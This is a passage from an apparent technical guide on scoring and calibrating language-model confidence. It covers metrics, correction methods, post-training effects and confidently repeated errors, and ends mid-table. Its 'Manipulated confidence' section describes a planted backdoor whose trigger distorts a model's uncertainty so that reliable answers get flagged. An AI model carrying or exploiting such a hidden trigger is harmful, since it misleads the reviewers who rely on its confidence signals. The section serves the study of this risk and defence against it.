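*Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to score a single reasoning chain. At each position, both models receive the same text and compute probabilities for the next token. If the two distributions differ by more than a threshold, the method counts that token as divergent.

The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

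JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

The divergence, measured in bits, ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no tokens. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other reverses them, the divergence is 0.53. Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.50 for the Qwen2.5 models and 0.60 for Qwen3, so this example would exceed the first threshold but not the second.

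The simplest version starts with a confidence of 0.95 and subtracts 0.09 for each divergent token, down to a minimum of 0.05. A chain with three such tokens gets 0.68. A second version raises the chain's average token probability to the power m + 4, where m is the number of divergent tokens.

Li and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of maths problems, using a smaller model from the same family for comparison. They measured AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

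| Score | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three scores based on the whole chain's token probabilities | 32.7% to 42.4% | 0.727 to 0.738 |
| Count of divergent tokens | 13.0% | 0.753 |
| Count combined with average token probability | 13.2% | 0.808 |

ECE improved so much partly because the count can lower confidence to 0.05, whereas average token probabilities stay high even on difficult problems. AUROC is a better test of whether the count adds information, and the count alone improved it only a little. Combining the count with token probability helped more. Longer chains also give two models more places to disagree, so Mallappa's test for the effect of length would be useful here too.

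The method can also score a model that returns no probabilities, as long as it returns its reasoning text. Li and colleagues ran two small Qwen2.5 models on reasoning chains from DeepSeek-V3.2 and counted the places where the two disagreed. Using this count instead of DeepSeek's stated confidence reduced average ECE from 32.1–40.2% to 13.7–16.3%, depending on how they had asked for the confidence. But the count often ranked the answers less well. Combining it with the stated confidence kept AUROC within about 2 points of that of the stated confidence alone and still lowered ECE on every problem set.

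### The shape of entropy over the steps

Zhao's method tracks whether a model becomes more certain of its answer as it reasons. It generates one chain at a temperature of 0.1 and divides it into steps. After each step, it samples five short continuations at temperature 0.7 and calculates the entropy of their final answers.

Suppose the five continuations after the first step give 12 twice and three other numbers once each. The entropy is 1.33 nats. After the second step, four give 12 and one gives 15, so the entropy falls to 0.50. After the third, the split is three to two, and the entropy rises to 0.67. Zhao calls this chain non-monotone because its entropy rose by more than 0.01 nats at one step. A chain whose entropy falls or stays level throughout is monotone.

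On 300 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right on 68.8% of the 221 reasoning chains in which entropy never rose and 46.8% of the other 79. Accuracy was 50.8% for chains with one rise and 28.6% for those with two or more. The total fall in entropy from start to finish did not predict correctness.

Zhao found the same pattern in other runs:

| Run | Monotone | Non-monotone | Gap (percentage points) |
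|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 300 problems, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8% | 46.8% | 21.9 |
| GSM8K, 300 problems, Mistral-7B | 72.3% | 37.6% | 34.7 |
| GSM8K, all 1,319 problems | 93.2% | 81.7% | 11.5 |
| MATH-500, 500 problems | 63.7% | 30.4% | 33.3 |

The size of the effect is uncertain. Overall accuracy was 63% in the first run of 300 problems, but the figures for all 1,319 problems imply about 89%. A random sample of 300 wouldn't differ that much by chance, so something other than the number of problems must have changed. When Zhao repeated the experiment with three random seeds, the average gap was 9.1 points.

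Ordinary voting, which ranks problems by agreement among three complete chains, also did slightly better than Zhao's entropy method. When only the 73.7% of problems ranked safest are answered, voting gets 70.6% of them right using about 830 tokens per problem, while the entropy method gets 68.8% right using about 1,500. The entropy method does show the step at which the model became less certain, which could help someone find a mistake.

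### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over a series of steps. The experiments above used biographies, exam questions and maths problems, so they don't show how well these scores would detect an agent's mistakes. Fu and colleagues mention one method proposed for agents, soft self-consistency (2024), which weights candidates by the model's probabilities when no single answer dominates the vote.

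Agents have the same problem as reasoning chains. If an agent opens the wrong file at step 3, its edit at step 10 may still have a high probability given everything it has read since. Resampling the tenth action would only test whether the agent makes the same choice from that point, so it would probably miss the earlier mistake.

Running the whole task several times in separate copies of the environment would test all the choices together. But this takes a lot of computation, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be repeated safely. A check that takes less computation is to sample several proposed actions before a step that is hard to undo, without carrying any of them out. The program should compare what the actions would do, since two different commands can have the same effect.

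Each additional step is also another chance for a false alarm. If a check wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, an agent that takes 50 sound steps has a 92% chance of being flagged at least once. A threshold that works for single answers may therefore raise too many false alarms to be usable for an agent.

### What remains measurable when reasoning is hidden

Models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 don't return their raw reasoning, so most methods for scoring a reasoning chain can't be used on them.

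| Check | What it needs | Possible with hidden reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers from complete repeated runs | Final answers | Yes |
| Testing claims against fresh samples or with short questions | Final answers | Yes |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Alternative tokens in the final answer | Only if the API returns them |
| DeepConf | Alternative tokens throughout the chain | No |
| Divergent tokens | The text of the chain | No |
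| Entropy trajectories | The text of the chain, and a way to continue from partway through | No |

A summary of the reasoning can't replace the full chain. Its wording can differ from the original, and its token probabilities, if the API returned any, would be for the summary's tokens, not those of the original reasoning.

Some APIs report the number of reasoning tokens. In Mallappa's experiment, shorter chains were more often correct, so a user could sample a question several times and check whether the answers that used the most reasoning tokens are also the ones that disagree with the others. The experiment used one small model on maths problems, so a team should test this on its own graded questions before relying on it.

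## Testing and correcting the score against known answers

Answers with a confidence score of 0.95 aren't necessarily right 95% of the time. To find out what a score means for a particular model and task, a team has to compare it with how often answers with that score are right, using answers that someone has checked. The team can then use the same comparison to correct the score.

### The procedure

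1. Collect a few hundred questions that represent the intended use, ideally a random sample of what real users have asked.
2. Generate the answers with the same model version, prompt, temperature and number of samples that the finished application will use. Record the score for each answer.
3. Label each answer correct or incorrect without looking at its score. Decide beforehand how to treat refusals and partly correct answers.
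4. Split the questions at random into two parts. Closely related questions, such as several about one document, should go into the same part.
5. Measure discrimination and calibration on the first part, and fit a correction there if the score needs one.
6. Apply the correction to the second part without changing it, and measure both properties again.

A team should test the exact signal it plans to use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

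### Measuring discrimination and calibration

Suppose a team grades 100 answers, and the score takes only two values:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 12 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 22 | 18 | 55% | 0.05 |

ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

For AUROC, the program pairs each of the 70 correct answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, making 2,100 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 48 × 18 = 864 pairs, and the two scores tie in 972. Each tie counts as half a pair, so AUROC is (864 + 486) / 2,100, or 0.64.

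Suppose the program replaces 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.60 with 0.55. ECE on these answers drops to 0, but AUROC stays at 0.64 because the order of the answers hasn't changed. The corrected numbers are easier to interpret but no better at picking out the wrong answers.

The ECE of 0 is also too low, because the team calculated it on the same answers it used to choose the new values. Even if 80% and 55% were the true long-run rates, another 100 answers would give an ECE of about 0.05 on average by chance. The procedure therefore keeps a second part for testing.

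Real scores usually take many values, so calculating expected calibration error (ECE) requires grouping them into bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0. The choice of bins affects the result. Suppose 50 answers have a confidence of 0.90, another 50 have 0.70, and 80% of each group are correct. ECE is 0.10 if the groups have separate bins, but 0 if they share one, because their average confidence is also 0.80. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, which shows the direction of the error. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

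### The Brier score

Giving all 100 answers a confidence of 0.70 would also produce an ECE of 0, although that score couldn't single out any errors. The Brier score avoids this weakness by measuring the squared error of each answer's confidence:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence, and yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.

| Confidence values | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
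|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.2095 |
| Corrected: 0.80 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.1950 |
| 0.70 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2100 |

The original score is barely better than giving every answer a score of 0.70, because its overconfidence cancels almost all the benefit of how it ranks the answers. Correcting the score recovers that benefit.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so exaggerating confidence can't improve the expected result. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty for a confidence of q is 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q². This is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.24, and rises to 0.40 at q = 1.

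### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how often a system would be wrong if it answered only the questions with the highest confidence. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the example, reaching 80% coverage means accepting all 60 answers at 0.95 and a random 20 of the 40 at 0.60.

| Coverage | Risk with this score | Risk with a perfect ranking | Risk with a random ranking |
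|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| 80% | 26% | 12.5% | 30% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The area under this curve, AURC, summarises the results at every level of coverage. It is 0.22 here, compared with 0.05 for a perfect ranking and 0.30 for a random one. An accuracy-rejection curve presents the same information by plotting the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system rejects its least confident ones.

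AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the score. When Ou and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.62 on both trivia questions and GSM8K maths problems. Its AURC was 0.65 on the trivia and 0.95 on the maths, where the model answered without reasoning and was nearly always wrong. AURC is therefore suitable for comparing scores on the same set of answers, but not across tasks.

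### Similar ranking, different calibration

Ou and colleagues' trivia results also show why a team has to measure discrimination and calibration separately:

| Model | Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Sequence probability | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Sequence probability | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Perplexity | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

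Perplexity and sequence probability rank the answers about equally well on each model. On the 1B model, perplexity has more than twice the expected calibration error (ECE) of sequence probability, but on the 3B model its ECE is lower.

If a score is close to 0 for every answer, its ECE and Brier score both roughly equal the share of correct answers. Sequence probability fits this pattern on both models, probably because multiplying many token probabilities produces tiny numbers. Its ECE would then have risen from 0.29 to 0.52 simply because the larger model got more answers right. The perplexity-based confidence was probably too high, so the same improvement in accuracy reduced its ECE.

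In both cases, ECE changed but the scores did not get noticeably better or worse at finding errors. A team that chose between the scores by ECE alone would pick a different one for each model, although a simple correction could remove much of the difference in ECE.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects confidence with a single number, T. For a score between 0 and 1, the program converts the confidence p into log-odds, divides by T, and converts the result back:

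corrected log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) / T

To find T, the program tries different values on the graded answers and keeps the one that gives the actual labels the highest probability. In the example, the log-odds of 0.95 and 0.60 are 2.94 and 0.41. The best T is about 2.12, and dividing the log-odds by it lowers the confidence values to 0.80 and 0.55. A T below 1 would raise any confidence value that is already above 0.5.

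Temperature scaling uses a formula similar to the one for sampling temperature, but it changes only the reported confidence, after the model has generated the answer. Sampling temperature affects which tokens the decoder draws, so it can change the answer itself. A team can therefore sample at temperature 1 and correct the confidence with a T of 2.12, even if the API doesn't let it set the sampling temperature.

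Scaling a single score with a positive T never changes the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same. Rescaling the logits of all the options in multiple-choice questions can change how answers to different questions rank, and so can change AUROC. Suppose the top option has a probability of 0.60 on one question, with one other option at 0.40. On another question, the top option has 0.65, and three other options share the rest equally. With T at 2, the top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.44, so the answer to the second question now ranks below the answer to the first.

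### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5. If only 40% of the answers at 0.60 were correct, no positive T could lower their confidence to 0.40. Platt scaling can, because it fits a slope and a constant:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·x + b)))

Here x is the original score. If x is the log-odds of a probability, a slope of 0.71 and a constant of −0.69 would turn a probability of 0.95 into 0.80 and 0.60 into 0.40. Platt scaling can also convert scores that aren't probabilities, such as semantic entropy or a count of divergent tokens, into confidence values.

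Both methods assume that the correction follows a smooth curve of a particular shape. Isotonic regression requires only that a higher score never gets a lower corrected confidence. Suppose four groups of 20 answers, in order of increasing score, are 40%, 60%, 50% and 90% correct. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving corrected confidences of 0.40, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.90.

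This flexibility makes isotonic regression more likely to fit noise in a small sample. With only a few hundred graded answers, temperature or Platt scaling is usually safer. Merging groups also creates tied scores, which can change AUROC slightly.

None of these corrections can separate answers that have the same score. After correction, the 12 wrong answers that scored 0.95 still have the same score as the 48 correct ones, and some of the 12 may be stable errors.

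### How post-training changes calibration

The correction a model needs depends on how its developer trained it. OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 showed calibration worsening after reinforcement learning, and more recent experiments on open models provide more complete evidence.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each trivia or maths question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence and graded that group's answer.

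Nearly all the base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or one sentence. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

The training objectives may explain this. Suppose the available evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%, and the model gives A a probability of q. Pretraining minimises the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. Many reasoning models instead learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

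| Probability given to A | Average pretraining loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.520 |
| 0.70 | 0.696 | 0.540 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.598 |

The pretraining loss is lowest when q matches the true chance of 60%, but the reward keeps rising as q approaches 1. A model with q at 0.99 would answer A in nearly every sample and be right only 60% of the time. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, so training may not push q that high. But *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximising average reward can concentrate much of a model's probability on single outputs.

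Nakkiran and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this explanation in three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that had also been trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, while DPO trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. All three versions belong to one family of 7-billion-parameter models, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

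### Calibration after reasoning

Reasoning before an answer can make a model underconfident as well as overconfident. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through maths problems, the models became underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave it. If 30 of 50 samples typically agree on the right answer, confidence is 0.60 while accuracy is close to 100%.

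Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on a harder set of maths problems. Applying the same correction to both sets would therefore make the confidence scores less accurate on at least one of them.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model tends to be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own final answers before it writes the first token. This is easier when a question asks for a capital city than when it poses a maths problem that takes many steps. To test the idea, they trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 models to predict those distributions on GSM8K. The models whose add-ons predicted more accurately were also better calibrated. They also prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if a certain kind of adjustment to its confidence can't reduce its loss. The claim that pretraining achieves this is still a conjecture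 with partial support.

Work on reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly reports overconfidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) substantially worsens calibration on tasks outside the training domain. One reason is that a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-grounded answer, and declining to answer earns no more than a mistake. The paper's alternative, which has the model state its confidence and rewards both correctness and calibration, improved calibration on those tasks.

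Researchers disagree about whether improving a model's calibration has to lower its accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the two objectives pull the model's weights in conflicting directions. They report that training reasoning and confidence separately improved calibration while keeping accuracy about the same as a standard method's. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that accuracy and calibration improved together on maths and code when training gave more weight to answers whose outcome differed most from the model's confidence. Each paper tested its own method, but both agree that rewarding correctness alone doesn't produce good calibration.

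People who use a finished model through an API can't retrain it, so they have to correct its scores without changing the model. If the weights are open, another option may be to use the model's pretrained version to calibrate its post-trained version, as *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes.

### Wrong labels

AUROC and ECE are only as reliable as the labels. Suppose the grader in the 100-answer example mislabels a random 10% of the correct answers and a random 10% of the wrong ones. The measured AUROC falls from 0.64 to 0.61, and ECE rises from 0.11 to 0.15. A better detector would lose more AUROC from the same errors, with a true value of 0.90 measured as 0.80.

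Random grading errors don't favour one score over another. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that a bias shared by the score and the grader is a more serious problem. Its main example is bias related to answer length.

Many studies have graded answers by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the reply "Paris" gets the maximum score of 1. "The capital of France is Paris" gets only 0.29 on the F1 version, because five of its six words aren't in the reference. With the common threshold of 0.5, this correct answer is marked wrong. Longer answers also tend to have lower sequence probability, so the low probability of this answer appears to be a successfully detected error.

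As an extreme example, suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 80% of each are correct. A score that uses only length, rating short answers as more confident, has a true AUROC of 0.50. If the grader marks every long answer wrong, the measured AUROC rises to 0.92.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty scores using seven graders, four models and four datasets. The ranking of the scores changed with the grader. Answer length alone did well when the grader used word overlap or embeddings, but came last when a language model did the grading. In a separate check on 450 answers, each labelled by four people, language-model judges agreed most closely with the annotators.

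Length may still carry some real information, since it did well in Ielanskyi and colleagues' comparison even though language models graded the answers. So it is a useful baseline for both short answers and reasoning chains.

Language-model judges can share other biases with a score. If the same model checks whether samples agree and grades the answers, a mistake about two similar dates could affect the score and the grade in the same way. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

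### Too few errors

The precision of AUROC often depends more on the number of wrong answers than on the total number of answers. With 70 correct and 30 wrong answers, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.64 runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.75. If only 5 of the 100 were wrong, the interval would be about twice as wide. A model that is right 98% of the time would produce 30 errors in about 1,500 graded answers.

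Some researchers deal with this by building a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Balancing the set barely affects AUROC but can change ECE a lot. If the team in the example kept all 30 wrong answers and a random 30 of the 70 correct ones, AUROC would stay around 0.64, but ECE would rise from 0.11 to about 0.29. A correction fitted to the balanced set would make the confidence values too low in normal use.

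Li and colleagues appear to have used balanced test sets, in which about half the answers were correct. With Qwen2.5-7B, they report an ECE of 45% for the average token probability on one set of maths problems, where the model's accuracy was 76%, and 44% on another, where its accuracy was 9%. Average token probabilities are usually high, and a confidence of about 0.95 on both sets would give an ECE of about 19% on the first and 86% on the second. If half the answers in each test were correct, the same confidence would give about 45% on both, close to the reported figures. Their ECE of 13% for the count of divergent tokens may therefore not apply to a realistic mix of questions.

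A team can grade extra answers that are likely to be wrong and still get a realistic result if it weights the graded answers. If it grades every answer with a low score but only a random tenth of the others, each answer in that tenth should count ten times.

### A new domain or model version

A score that works on one kind of question may fail on another. Ou and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on trivia, maths and programming questions, which the model answered without reasoning first. The table gives the AUROC values.

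| Score | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Degree of uncertainty | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Sequence probability separated correct from incorrect answers nearly as well as P(True) on trivia, but no better than chance on programming. The programming benchmark, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, so its AUROC values are uncertain by about 0.05. Sequence probability was also less well calibrated on maths (ECE 0.49) than on trivia (ECE 0.22).

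A correction learned from one kind of question can mislead when applied to another. Suppose a team finds that 80% of answers scored 0.95 on general questions are correct, so it corrects that score to 0.80. If it then uses the system for legal questions, where only 50% of such answers are correct, the corrected score overstates their reliability by 0.30. An average over both kinds of question could hide this error, so the team should report results for each important topic separately.

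Changing the model can have an even larger effect. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability were correct only 55% of the time. A correction fitted to GPT-3.5 would therefore have lowered GPT-4's probability for these answers to about 0.55, far below their actual accuracy.

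Both models are now old, but the same mistake is possible with any upgrade. A team can guard against it by keeping its graded questions and repeating the test whenever the model, prompt, reasoning effort or sampling settings change. The team will have to grade the new answers, because the existing labels apply only to the old answers.

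## Wrong answers that are confident and repeatable

Resampling can't distinguish a stable error from a correct answer. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Sydney" with probability 0.98 when asked for the capital of Australia, and correctly answers "Paris" with probability 0.98 when asked for the capital of France. For each question, the chance that ten samples all give that answer is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Drawing 100 samples would only measure the 0.98 more precisely. Changing the temperature doesn't help either. If each question has one alternative answer, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability to 0.875 and the chance of ten matching samples to 26% for both questions.

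Keeping only the answers that match across repeated samples doesn't lower the error rate among answers a model gives with high probability. If 5% of the answers the model gives with probability 0.98 are wrong, then 5% of those it repeats in ten out of ten samples are wrong too.

### Where stable errors come from

If nearly every training document on a subject repeats the same mistake, a model minimizes its pretraining loss by giving that mistake a high probability. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delusions of Large Language Models* by training models on facts about invented entities mixed with false answers. Confident errors increased faster when the false answers were concentrated on one alternative than when they varied.

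Some confident errors appeared even without false training data. For each error, the data contained an average of 27 similar questions with the same answer, which probably interfered with learning the right one. After the researchers removed the most similar questions and retrained the model, confident errors fell from 0.7% to 0.1% of questions.

Reasoning can also lead to the same wrong answer repeatedly, for example if a model misreads a problem the same way in every chain. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, drawing eight samples per problem. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

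C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and nₐ is the number that give a particular answer a. If six samples are wrong, four of them giving 12 and two giving 15, C is (12 + 2) / 30, or 0.47. These are some of the averages:

| Benchmark | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-32B | 0.30 | 0.49 |
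| AIME (contest maths) | Qwen3-8B | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, ten options) | Qwen3-32B | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons. The increase also appeared when Althoubi looked only at problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, so harder problems don't explain it.

Reasoning still helped overall, reducing the share of problems where fewer than half the samples were correct from 37% to 14%. But the remaining errors were more likely to match one another. Token probabilities could also mislead. On the 8B model, Althoubi reports that a higher log probability for the final answer predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

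Misleading context can also cause confident, repeatable errors. If a document in the prompt gives a false date, a model may copy it in every sample. Unanswerable questions can have a similar effect. Bera and colleagues found that uncertainty signals were nearly useless on such questions because Mistral-7B consistently invented an answer instead of declining.

Post-training that concentrates probability on one answer can make any of these errors more repeatable. Althoubi cites a 2026 finding by Saha and colleagues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduces the variety of next steps in a model's reasoning.

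### How common stable errors are

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. It counted an error as stable if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. On science questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models got larger, while stable errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

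The low temperature makes this definition fairly broad. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.90 at temperature 1, and a single other answer has the remaining 0.10. All 15 samples would match 83% of the time at temperature 0.5, compared with 21% of the time at temperature 1.

Xu and colleagues instead counted a wrong answer as high-confidence if its score was above the average for the model's correct answers. The table shows their results on TriviaQA, with agreement among samples as the score.

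| Model | Wrong answers (share of all questions) | Wrong with high agreement (share of all questions) | High-agreement share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 7.9% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 12.8% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8% | 5.8% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.7% | 10.4% | 42% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.4% | 9.2% | 53% |

The two largest models made the fewest mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes had high agreement. The comparison is approximate because each model has its own threshold.

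Results can be even worse on difficult questions. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond when more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure is uncertain because students on a graduate course submitted the runs without recording the exact model version.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can also give a confident wrong answer to a question that it usually gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters:

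1. They selected trivia and search-engine questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5.
2. They put extra text before each question. One version was a child's request for help with a school project. The other was a story about two students taking a test, with a few spelling mistakes.
3. They kept the questions that the model now got wrong with greedy decoding.
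4. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from correct ones.

For between 10% and 40% of the errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold. Instruction tuning made these confident errors a worse problem. About 20% of the errors from the base version of Mistral-7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the errors from the instruction-tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9. When the researchers tried withholding uncertain answers, a filter based on how much the sampled answers varied missed the most errors.

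In a follow-up, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sorted errors by certainty and by whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly:

| | Low certainty | High certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | Hesitation | Certainty misalignment |
| Lacks the knowledge | Informed hedging | Uninformed guess |

The same six-answer test of knowledge was also run with more ordinary prompts, such as a polite request for help or an instruction to be accurate. Between 4% and 14% of the answers that had been correct six times out of six became wrong, depending on the model, questions and prompt. For example, Llama-3.1-8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

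High-certainty cases made up 9% to 43% of the errors on questions the model could answer. With ordinary prompts, Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer, and about 18% of such errors had a high first-token probability. It was therefore confidently wrong on roughly 1% of the questions it could answer.

The researchers also checked whether the result depended on sampling at temperature 1. When they calculated semantic entropy for the Mistral models at temperature 0.5, even more errors counted as certain, as expected.

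Six correct answers are only indirect evidence of knowledge, so the researchers tested their classification by steering the models, which means shifting their internal activations in the direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the model had passed, compared with 5% to 7% on questions it had always failed.

Certainty misalignment can persist across repeated samples but disappear when the prompt changes, so asking the question again in a plain prompt may expose it. A second unusual prompt is less reliable because it can produce the same errors. Among questions that Mistral-7B got wrong with a high first-token probability under at least one of two prompts, an average of 41% had these high-probability errors under both. The overlap was 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Rewording is also unlikely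 to expose an uninformed guess, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia from a model that never answers "Canberra".

### Why the other errors are still worth catching

Sebastian Farquhar, who helped develop semantic entropy, says in the University of Oxford's *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He adds that the most dangerous AI failures are confident and systematic. His colleague Yarin Gal argues that the extra computation is still worthwhile where reliability matters, because generating answers takes few resources.

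Xu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B got 24.7% of the questions wrong, including 10.4% of all questions that it got wrong with high agreement. If a filter removed every other error and no correct answers, about 12% of the remaining answers would be wrong, roughly half the original error rate. A real filter would also remove some correct answers, and users may take agreement as proof and stop checking the answers that remain.

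### Manipulated confidence

Confidence scores are also less trustworthy if someone has tampered with the model. In *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024), Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt activates. On multiple-choice questions, the trigger spread the model's probabilities much more evenly across the options without changing its chosen answer.

An attacker could use this to make a system flag reliable answers, which would waste reviewers' time or lead them to ignore warnings. The attack requires access to the model's weights or training, so the main risk is in models from untrusted sources. Ordinary test questions wouldn't reveal the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. The experiment increased the model's measured uncertainty, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could make wrong answers look certain.

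### Checks that use other information

Asking the model to reconsider is of little use against stable errors, since Xu and colleagues found that models were more likely to stand by high-confidence errors than by other errors. Checks that bring in other information have a better chance:

| Check | Stable errors it can catch | Stable errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Factual errors that a reliable document contradicts | Myths that the documents repeat, and faulty reasoning |
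| Comparison with other models | Errors specific to one model | Misconceptions that the models share |
| Probe on hidden states | Errors that look different from correct answers inside the network | False associations that the model recalls like facts |
| Confidence stated in words | Errors on kinds of question where training has taught the model to be cautious | Individual falsehoods that resemble well-known facts |

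### Retrieval

Xu and colleagues gave three models 20 relevant passages for each TriviaQA question. The table shows accuracy and the share of questions with a high-confidence error, with confidence this time measured by token probability.

| Model | Accuracy without passages | Accuracy with passages | Errors without passages | Errors with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 88.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
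| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9% | 87.6% | 8.3% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.6% | 81.7% | 14.6% | 4.1% |

Retrieval removed 65% to 72% of the high-confidence errors and also raised accuracy. A program can use retrieval as a check by comparing the model's answers with and without documents and flagging any that change. The benefit may be smaller on subjects with few reliable sources, since answers to trivia questions are usually easy to look up.

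### Comparison with other models

A second model is useful if its mistakes differ from the first model's. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error.

Xu and colleagues used three other models to vote on each answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, stricter voting rules removed more errors but also rejected many correct answers:

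| Votes required | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | High-confidence errors kept | Accuracy of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
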